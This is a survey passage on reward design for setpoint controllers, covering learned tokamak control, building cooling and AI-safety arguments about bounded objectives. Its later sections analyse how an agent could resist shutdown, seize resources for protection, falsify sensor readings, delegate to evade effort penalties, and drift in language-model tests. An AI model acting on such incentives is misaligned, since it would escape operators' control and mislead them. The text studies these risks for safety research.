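Learned controllers have gone further in fusion research, where several have run on real machines. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues trained an agent in a simulator, then used the agent to control the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The agent adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and produced a range of plasma shapes.

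Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe and improve this method. They convert each error, such as the error in the plasma's current or shape, into a score x between 0 and 1. The reward at each step combines the scores using weights w and a setting α:

reward = Σ w x e^(αx) / Σ w e^(αx).

With α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average, and with a strongly negative α it is close to the lowest score. If two equally weighted quantities score 1 and 0.2, their average is 0.6, but α = −5 gives a reward of 0.21. The agent therefore can't make up for a badly shaped plasma by controlling the plasma's current perfectly, though it can still make up for a bad moment with good ones, because the rewards add up over time.

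Degrave and colleagues' controllers often left a lasting error in the plasma's current. The policy chose its action from only the present measurements and targets, so it had no record of past error. Tracey and colleagues added the average error so far as an input and compared three simulated training runs with it to three without. The lasting error in the current was considerably smaller with the new input, while errors in the plasma's shape were slightly larger.

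The average differs slightly from integral action. If the error settles at a constant value, the average approaches that value, so a linear controller that responds to the average eventually acts like a proportional controller and leaves some lasting error. This may matter little on TCV, where experiments last one or two seconds, but it would matter in a plant that runs for months. Tracey and colleagues chose the average because it keeps the network's inputs in a convenient range, and they mention the accumulated error as an alternative.

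The reward was another source of inaccuracy. The original version gave a full score for any shape error up to 0.005, or 0.5 cm if the setting is in metres, so agents had no incentive to reduce the error further once it was within that band. On a task that only required holding a simple shape, agents trained with this reward had an average error of 0.57 cm. When Tracey and colleagues changed the reward so that only an error of zero earned the full score, the average error fell to 0.20 cm.

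In a harder task, the agent had to form a complicated shape before holding it. Agents trained with the stricter reward from the start rarely found the shape, because anything far from the target earned almost nothing. Agents trained first with the looser reward and then with the stricter one reduced the error in the position of an important point in the magnetic field by 57 per cent. Tracey and colleagues report that experiments on TCV confirmed their simulation results.

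### Holding a plasma at the right height

Tall plasmas hold heat well but are unstable. A small movement up or down grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it, and a plasma that escapes control can damage the machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 38 per cent of 251 recent experiments on their machine in China ended in a disruption, and that vertical movement caused 77 per cent of those disruptions.

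If Z is the plasma's distance above or below its target, their agent's reward is

r = |previous Z| − |present Z|.

As with Keramati and Gutkin's fall in drive, the total of this reward depends only on the first and last distances unless the designer discounts it. A training episode ends when the plasma is 5 cm from its target. Without discounting, a run that starts at 1 cm therefore totals −4 if it loses the plasma and −3.9 if it holds the plasma at 4.9 cm. The reward includes no further penalty for losing the plasma, so the incentive to keep it comes from discounting and from the chance to bring it closer later.

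In simulation, Xing and colleagues compared the agent with PID and LQR controllers. They designed the LQR controller and trained the agent on a model of one experiment, then tested all the controllers on a model of another. The target height rose by 50 mm and returned to its starting point within a quarter of a second.

| Controller | Time to settle | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Coil voltage |
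|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never | 96.1 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.2 | 36.8 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Learned with integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

LQR without an integral term had a large lasting error because the test plasma behaved differently from the model used to design the controller. Adding an integral term cut the error measure by about 90 per cent for LQR and almost 80 per cent for the learned agent.

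The two measures of accuracy also rank the controllers differently. A controller has settled once it stays within 5 mm of the target for 20 milliseconds, and whatever happens afterwards doesn't count. The learned agent without an integral term was the fastest to settle. It did worse than PID on the time-weighted error, which covers the whole test and counts late errors more heavily than early ones, the reverse of discounting.

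The agent's reward has no penalty for coil voltage, so its lower voltage was a by-product of training. An engineer who needs to save power could not rely on getting the same result after retraining, and would have to add a voltage penalty to the reward.

Xing and colleagues then let the agent control the real machine for part of more than ten experiments, with the usual control system handling the rest. The agent kept the plasma stable while it was in control. In seven representative experiments, its average error was typically between 1 and 5 mm, similar to the PID controller's, and it used the coils less.

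Other groups are working on similar controllers. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an agent that uses raw magnetic measurements to control plasma in the DIII-D tokamak in the United States. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a later demonstration on DIII-D and work on three tokamaks in China.

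*Praxist* (2026) scores survival separately from accuracy in a simulated test of plasma controllers. Over 15 episodes with a combined maximum of 1,500 steps, the new controller kept the plasma going for 1,264 steps, a conventional design for 1,222, and a controller without feedback for 1,039. If the test had only added up errors, a controller that lost the plasma early would have had fewer errors to add. *Praxist* therefore also compares accuracy over a common period, in which the new controller's error was 2.86 and the conventional one's was 2.99.

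### Cooling buildings within limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward was minus the energy that the cooling plant used in each five-minute step. Comfort and safety were constraints, not part of the reward. The agent first discarded actions that it predicted would violate these constraints, then usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.

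The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's existing rule-based controllers at a university campus and 13 per cent less at a commercial building. It met the comfort requirements about as often as they did. According to the survey, these were two field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports power savings of up to 28 per cent over a rule-based controller, for a system that cools nine buildings at an Australian university. The agent uses forecasts to plan 24 hours ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again. This saved 8 per cent compared with a learned agent that didn't plan this way.

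In the reactor studies, the reward pulls the plant towards a setpoint, and the limits matter only when it strays. Rewarding an agent for saving energy in a building instead pushes the temperature towards a limit, because using less energy always earns more reward. If the permitted range is 20 to 24 °C, an agent that cools the building on a hot day will tend to keep it near 24 °C. A prediction half a degree too low can then take the building out of its range, so a designer who wants a margin for such errors has to build it into the limit.

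## Whether a setpoint objective limits what an agent will do

An agent that has to keep a building at 22 °C can meet its target exactly and then has nothing more to gain that hour, whereas an agent rewarded for saving energy always has a reason to save more. Some AI safety researchers hope this difference would restrain agents far more capable than a thermostat. Others reply that a capable agent with a setpoint would still have reasons to gather resources and resist interference, because both would help it hold the setpoint later.

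### The argument for several bounded targets

Roland Pihlakas argues for setpoints by contrasting them with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, restates his argument. Living things keep many quantities within a range, and too much of any of them is as harmful as too little. An agent with goals of this kind aims to stay within an optimal zone rather than to improve endlessly. Pihlakas expects this to lower the stakes of each goal and weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour.

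He also wants agents to have several such goals, combined so that excess in one can't make up for neglect of another. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) suggest training language models with concave utility functions, in which each further unit of a quantity adds less than the one before. They name two kinds, homeostatic and logarithmic, and would prefer to use both. In their simplest forms, a quantity x with a target x* contributes −(x − x*)², and a quantity y with no upper target, such as money, contributes log y.

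Squaring the errors makes the agent work most on whichever target is furthest off, much as the drive does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The logarithm has a similar effect on quantities without a target. If an agent can collect 100 units, 50 of each of two goods score log 50 + log 50 = 7.8, while 90 of one and 10 of the other score 6.8. A plain sum would be 100 in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to balance the two goods. With that sum, if one good were slightly easier to collect, the agent would collect only that one.

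These functions limit what the agent can gain from any one quantity, but the homeostatic function has no lower limit. Its penalty is the square of the deviation, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 100-degree deviation has an expected penalty of 0.001 × 100² = 10, the same as a guaranteed deviation of about 3.2 degrees. If the penalty were equal to the deviation, the same risk would be as bad as a guaranteed deviation of 0.1 degrees. Squaring therefore makes the agent give up far more to prevent rare disasters. A reactor's designer may want this, but it also gives the agent a reason to take elaborate precautions.

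Giving an agent several targets restrains those precautions only if they disturb one of the targets. If the agent could protect its cooling by taking electricity from a nearby town, a target for the town's supply would lower the utility of doing so. Without such a target, the town's loss would not affect the agent's utility.

### What an agent would give up for protection

Critics of the argument say that if an agent acts to reduce the future chance of leaving its setpoint, it is still a maximiser, because it can always reduce that chance a little further. If it doesn't, they say, it only corrects deviations after they happen, and is too weak for the tasks people want advanced agents for.

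The pump from the earlier example shows the force of the first half. The agent receives 1 for every hour in the band, with γ = 0.999, and a trip ends the rewards for good. If p is the hourly risk of a trip, the expected return is 1/(1 − (1 − p)γ):

| Hourly risk of a trip | Return with γ = 0.999 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.91 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9.99 |
| 0.00001 | 990 | 10.00 |
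| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

Cutting the risk of a trip from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the return from about 500 to about 909. If the agent could make this improvement by taking the coolant out of its band for some time, with no risk of a trip during the work, it would accept up to 597 hours outside the band, or about 25 days. It would do so even though the hourly reward is bounded and it gains nothing from a temperature above 300 °C.

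Any objective that scores future outcomes gives the agent this incentive to protect its future success, even if the objective doesn't add up rewards. If the agent instead maximised its chance of staying in the band for 500 hours, the same improvement would raise that chance from 0.61 to 0.95.

The bound does make each further precaution less valuable. The first tenfold reduction in risk is worth 409, the second 81 and the third 9, so an agent will eventually stop adding protection, but only if doing so lowers its reward. A precaution that uses other people's money, or prevents an operator from switching the agent off, may not lower the reward at all, and then even a gain of 9 is enough to justify it.

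A feedback controller that responds only to present error has no term for future risk. It would not add a backup pump, because nothing in its formula depends on whether the first one will fail. It can still do its own task well, but engineers have to anticipate the failures and install the backup. An agent that replaced those engineers would need to plan ahead.

### Short horizons, thresholds and limited effort

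The dilemma leaves out agents that plan ahead only to a limited extent. One way to limit planning is to use a short horizon. With γ = 0.9, an agent that cuts the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises its return by only 0.08, less than it gets from five minutes in the band. It can still plan about ten hours ahead, for example by cooling the plant before an expected rise in demand.

The short horizon also makes the agent worse at long-term maintenance, because it makes the agent indifferent to distant failure as well as distant protection. The agent would choose the reserve tank over the pump, as an agent with γ = 0.99 did earlier. A designer could leave decisions about long-term protection to people and have the agent handle the next few hours.

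An agent could instead act only when the risk it predicts is above a threshold. The pump already meets the earlier limit of a 20 per cent chance of a trip in the next 200 hours, so the agent has no reason to improve it. If the limit were 1 per cent, the agent would have to reduce the hourly risk to about 0.00005, but would gain nothing by reducing it further. This agent can anticipate trouble and plan to prevent it without always having a reason to do more.

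A setpoint agent's threshold limits how much protection it needs, but not how it obtains it. If buying a better pump and seizing control of the power grid would both bring the risk below 1 per cent, the threshold alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the pump. A threshold that no available action can meet is worse, because the agent never reaches a point where it can stop.

The designer could also penalise effort. If each tenfold reduction in risk carried a penalty of 20 units of reward, the agent would make the first two reductions but not the third, which would gain it only 9. But the agent could avoid a penalty on its own effort by delegating. Suppose it could write a program, for a one-off penalty of 5, that keeps reducing the risk without any such penalty. The third reduction would then be worth making, and no penalty would limit the program to three.

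A defender can answer that the agent should count the program's side effects as its own, and that a harmful program would disturb the agent's other targets. This answer works to the extent that the agent can foresee those effects and its targets cover them. Penalising all resource use, including use by other programs or people, would address some of the remaining effects, but the designer would have to measure resource use outside the agent.

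### Holding the reading instead of the temperature

An agent receives only a reading of the coolant's temperature, and if its reward depends on that reading, it can succeed by changing the reading instead of the temperature. Suppose it can make the thermometer read 300 °C permanently. It then keeps earning reward even after the coolant boils. With γ = 0.999, its return is 1,000 as long as nobody repairs the sensor, compared with 500 for running the ordinary pump and 909 for running the protected one.

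A bounded target doesn't prevent an agent from faking its sensor reading. It may even make faking simpler, since one constant reading gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would then have the same reasons to protect the false reading as it had to protect the setpoint, for example by keeping technicians away from the thermometer.

Ordinary controllers also hold the sensor reading at the setpoint, rather than the coolant's actual temperature. If a sensor reads 1 degree too low, integral action brings the reading to 300 °C and the coolant to 301 °C. If the sensor sticks at 299 °C, the controller keeps adding heat until the equipment reaches a limit. But a conventional controller can't cause a false reading, because it has no action that alters the sensor. A more general agent might be able to cause one, especially if it can edit software or send instructions to staff.

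Designers can make tampering harder with several independent sensors and a separate system that shuts the plant down. They could also have the agent score its plans by the coolant temperature that a fixed model predicts. A plan to falsify the thermometer reading would then score badly, as long as the model represents that reading separately from the coolant's temperature. The agent would also have to be unable to change the model, or it could tamper with the model instead.

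### Agents that accept any good enough plan

A satisficer, such as the threshold agent above, accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, instead of looking for the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that such an agent would avoid extreme plans just because it has no need for them.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once by meeting a ghost, or survive and later reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The ghost is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, so a maximiser survives in four cases out of six. Survival gives the player more power in the sense that it keeps two outcomes available, while dying leaves only one.

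A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 has the same average chance of survival as the maximiser. In the four orders where the ghost is worth 10 or 5, one fruit is also acceptable, so the satisficer survives half the time. In the other two, only the fruits are acceptable, so it always survives. Its average chance of survival is therefore (4 × ½ + 2 × 1)/6 = 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0 makes all three outcomes acceptable, and the average is still 2/3.

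Turner and Tadepalli's general condition is retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set, rearranging those settings leads it to the larger set. If n different rearrangements always do this, and no two of them produce the same settings even from different starting points, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. They extend this to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, including satisficers that choose at random among acceptable plans and agents that choose plans by how close their expected utility is to a target.

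The result concerns outcomes rather than individual movements. A driver has to keep the car on the road to reach even a randomly chosen destination, although turning the steering wheel at random would soon cause a crash. An agent that can reach only the first room in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* can't be retargeted to another room by changing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will be easier to retarget, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

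Suppose a plant's coolant cools to 20 °C when the agent is switched off, and the designer could choose a setpoint of 20, 290, 300 or 310 °C. Three of the four setpoints give the agent a reason to stay switched on, because the coolant would not stay at those temperatures without it. A designer who chooses 300 °C can work this out from that setpoint alone, without counting how many others have the same effect.

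The designer could try to remove that reason by continuing to reward the agent after an authorised shutdown. A reward of 1 per hour would give a return of 1,000, which is more than the 909 from running the protected pump, so the agent would have a reason to provoke a shutdown. A reward of 0.5 per hour would give a return of 500, which would make the agent almost indifferent to shutdown with the ordinary pump but leave it a reason to resist with the protected one. The return after shutdown has to match what the agent expects from continuing, so the designer would have to adjust the reward whenever that expectation changes.

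### Criticism of the power-seeking theorems

Turner and Tadepalli state several limits of their theorem. It doesn't establish that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people. It doesn't apply if the decision-making method isn't retargetable. They also consider power-seeking less of a concern if the agent's interests match those of humans, and they don't see how to apply the theorem to settings with infinitely many states in which the agent has only partial information.

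Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that theorems of this kind give little support to predictions of catastrophe. He applies his objections to a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), in which an agent allocates resources among regions of the universe, and to one from a 2021 paper by Turner and others, which concerns optimal policies. He mentions Turner and Tadepalli's model only briefly. He mainly objects that the theorems' conclusions are too weak. An agent that would avoid being switched off wouldn't necessarily pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Similarly, many people would find more money useful for their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

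This objection overlaps with Pihlakas's case for several goals. A goal that makes power useful may not lead to extreme action if the agent has other goals that count against such action. Thorstad asks for an argument that advanced agents would lack these other goals or fail to act on them. He points out that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, although he accepts that an agent could understand a moral reason without acting on it.

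He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Counting rearranged reward functions shows what might happen if nobody used judgement in choosing one, but people choose rewards deliberately. Some of the dangers in the models may also have simple technical remedies, so the theorems' defenders need to explain why those remedies would fail. The shutdown reward looks like a simple remedy but is hard to set correctly, though this doesn't show that every remedy is.

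In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without information about its goals. The tendency to pursue power therefore predicts little about what an agent will do, though it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

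Tarsney criticises earlier theorems for assuming that the agent maximises, or has trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. This criticism applies better to the 2021 paper than to Turner and Tadepalli's, which was written to cover other ways of making decisions. His own analysis assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but it assigns utilities to final outcomes and doesn't require them to be sums of rewards. Replacing the sum with another objective therefore doesn't stop power from being useful.

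When the goal is a known setpoint, the designer has the kind of information that Tarsney considers missing in the general case. A second pump helps hold 300 °C, while control of a distant port probably doesn't. For a particular plant, the designer will probably learn more by listing what would help the agent hold its setpoint than by counting possible goals.

### Aiming for an expected total

The research project SatisfIA designs agents that meet a target without maximising. The agent's score is still added up over the steps of an episode, but the agent has to make the expected total equal a chosen number, called its aspiration. A satisficer with a threshold of 500 may accept a plan that scores 909, but an agent with an aspiration of 500 may do so only if it balances that plan with lower-scoring ones to keep the expected total at 500.

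The method first computes the highest and lowest expected totals the agent could achieve from each state and with each action, which form an interval. At each step, the agent picks an action whose interval contains its aspiration, or chooses randomly between two actions so that their average total equals the aspiration. After the action, the agent adjusts the aspiration to the new state. If the aspiration was halfway along the action's interval, it will be halfway along the new state's interval.

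SatisfIA illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent can walk to a market, which always succeeds, or take public transport, which gets there in time with a probability of 2/3. At the market it buys three or six apples. The expected total is therefore between 3 and 6 if it walks and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport.

Suppose the agent's aspiration is 3. It can walk and buy three apples. It can also take public transport, because 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, the lowest and highest expected totals for that option. If it arrives, its aspiration becomes 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, so it buys three or six apples with equal probability. Overall, an agent that takes public transport comes home with zero, three or six apples, each with a probability of 1/3. Both options have an expected total of 3, but only walking guarantees three apples.

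SatisfIA proves that the method achieves the aspiration exactly if the aspiration lies within the first state's interval, the episode is finite, no state can recur and the agent's model of the world is correct. Including the time in the state prevents recurrence, so a 500-hour run of the plant can meet these conditions if the agent's model has finitely many states, but an endless run can't.

Over 500 hours, the ordinary pump keeps the coolant in its band for an expected 394 hours, and the protected pump for 488. An agent with an aspiration of 394 hours therefore has no reason to protect the pump. But the aspiration doesn't rule out destructive behaviour, because the agent could reach the same expected total by protecting the pump and then, with a probability of 0.19, shutting off the cooling at the start.

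The same problem arises in SatisfIA's example of an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. A crude version of the method could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature correct. A setpoint, by contrast, requires the actual temperature to be near the target on each run.

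The project therefore uses the target mainly to leave room for other criteria. Usually only one or a few policies maximise a total, but many achieve a given lower value. Among these, the agent can prefer policies that vary less, change the world less, or are more predictable. In the shopping example, a preference for low variation selects walking. With these criteria, the agent's choices can depend on more than expected utility, so Turner and Tadepalli's result for rules that depend only on expected utility does not automatically apply.

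An aspiration has a drawback when the designer wants the best result. The operator of a nuclear plant would be unlikely to ask for 394 hours in the band if 488 were possible. SatisfIA also assumes that programmers write the decision rule themselves instead of letting it emerge from training, which rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network.

### Tests of language models

Most arguments about setpoint agents assume that the setpoint is the agent's actual objective, but with a language model, the designer often only describes the target in words. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept to such targets over ten runs of 100 steps each. At each step, the model saw the current values and its earlier actions and chose how much to consume. Pihlakas and colleagues add that the model also received a reward in text, which fell if a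 quantity went too far above its target.

When they had one quantity to hold, both models kept it close to the target and rarely failed. They corrected random changes and waited when the quantity was too high.

With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models had serious failures. They often did well at first, then raised one quantity far above its target while still controlling the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print parts of three such runs by GPT-4o mini:

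| Run | First quantity at step 100, relative to target | Second quantity at step 100, relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | +3 | +131 |
| Trial 4 | +5 | +227 |
| Trial 6 | +3 | +10,978 |

Random changes of a few units per step can't explain the result in trial 6, but they matter more in milder cases. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a quantity 1 unit below target, consumed 7 units, and was 15 above target five steps later. Random changes accounted for 9 of those 15 units. A simple rule that consumed exactly the shortfall, and nothing otherwise, would never have pushed a quantity above its target, though random changes still could have.

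Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimiser, but they report only the behaviour and make no claim about its mechanism. One of their possible explanations is that training favours plain sums of rewards, which would encourage a model to pursue one objective at the expense of another. Another is that the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions.

The second explanation fits trial 6 better. From step 31, the amounts the model chose for the second quantity usually rose by five at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, with occasional pauses. This looks like the continuation of a number sequence. The increases also reduced the model's reward, so an agent maximising that reward would have stopped.

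The remaining tasks gave mixed results. When the models had to harvest a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the best long-term yield, while GPT-4o mini let the stock grow and then took too little. In another task, the models had to divide a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns, but both models tended to collect only one. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved their performance, but in one run with the hint GPT-4o mini still ended with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other.

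Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading the records of each run, and don't report how often each kind occurred. Some runs succeeded throughout, but models that began to drift usually didn't recover. The benchmark gave the models no way to falsify a reading, so it doesn't test for tampering. Both models date from 2024, and the published results include no current model, so the failure rates of today's models on these tasks are unknown.

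*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines the broader problem of keeping to a goal, though its tasks didn't involve holding a setpoint. It reports that many language-model agents drift from their goals under pressure from the material in their context, even though most do very well on short, single-exchange tests. It recommends long simulations before deployment, close monitoring of what agents have in their context, and instructions that state every relevant constraint.

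If a simple controller can regulate a quantity, a designer can avoid relying on the language model to hold it at the target. The model could choose the setpoint within fixed limits and leave each adjustment to a feedback controller, much as the learned agent did in the molten-salt reactor study. A model that drifted could then choose a poor setpoint, but not one outside the limits.
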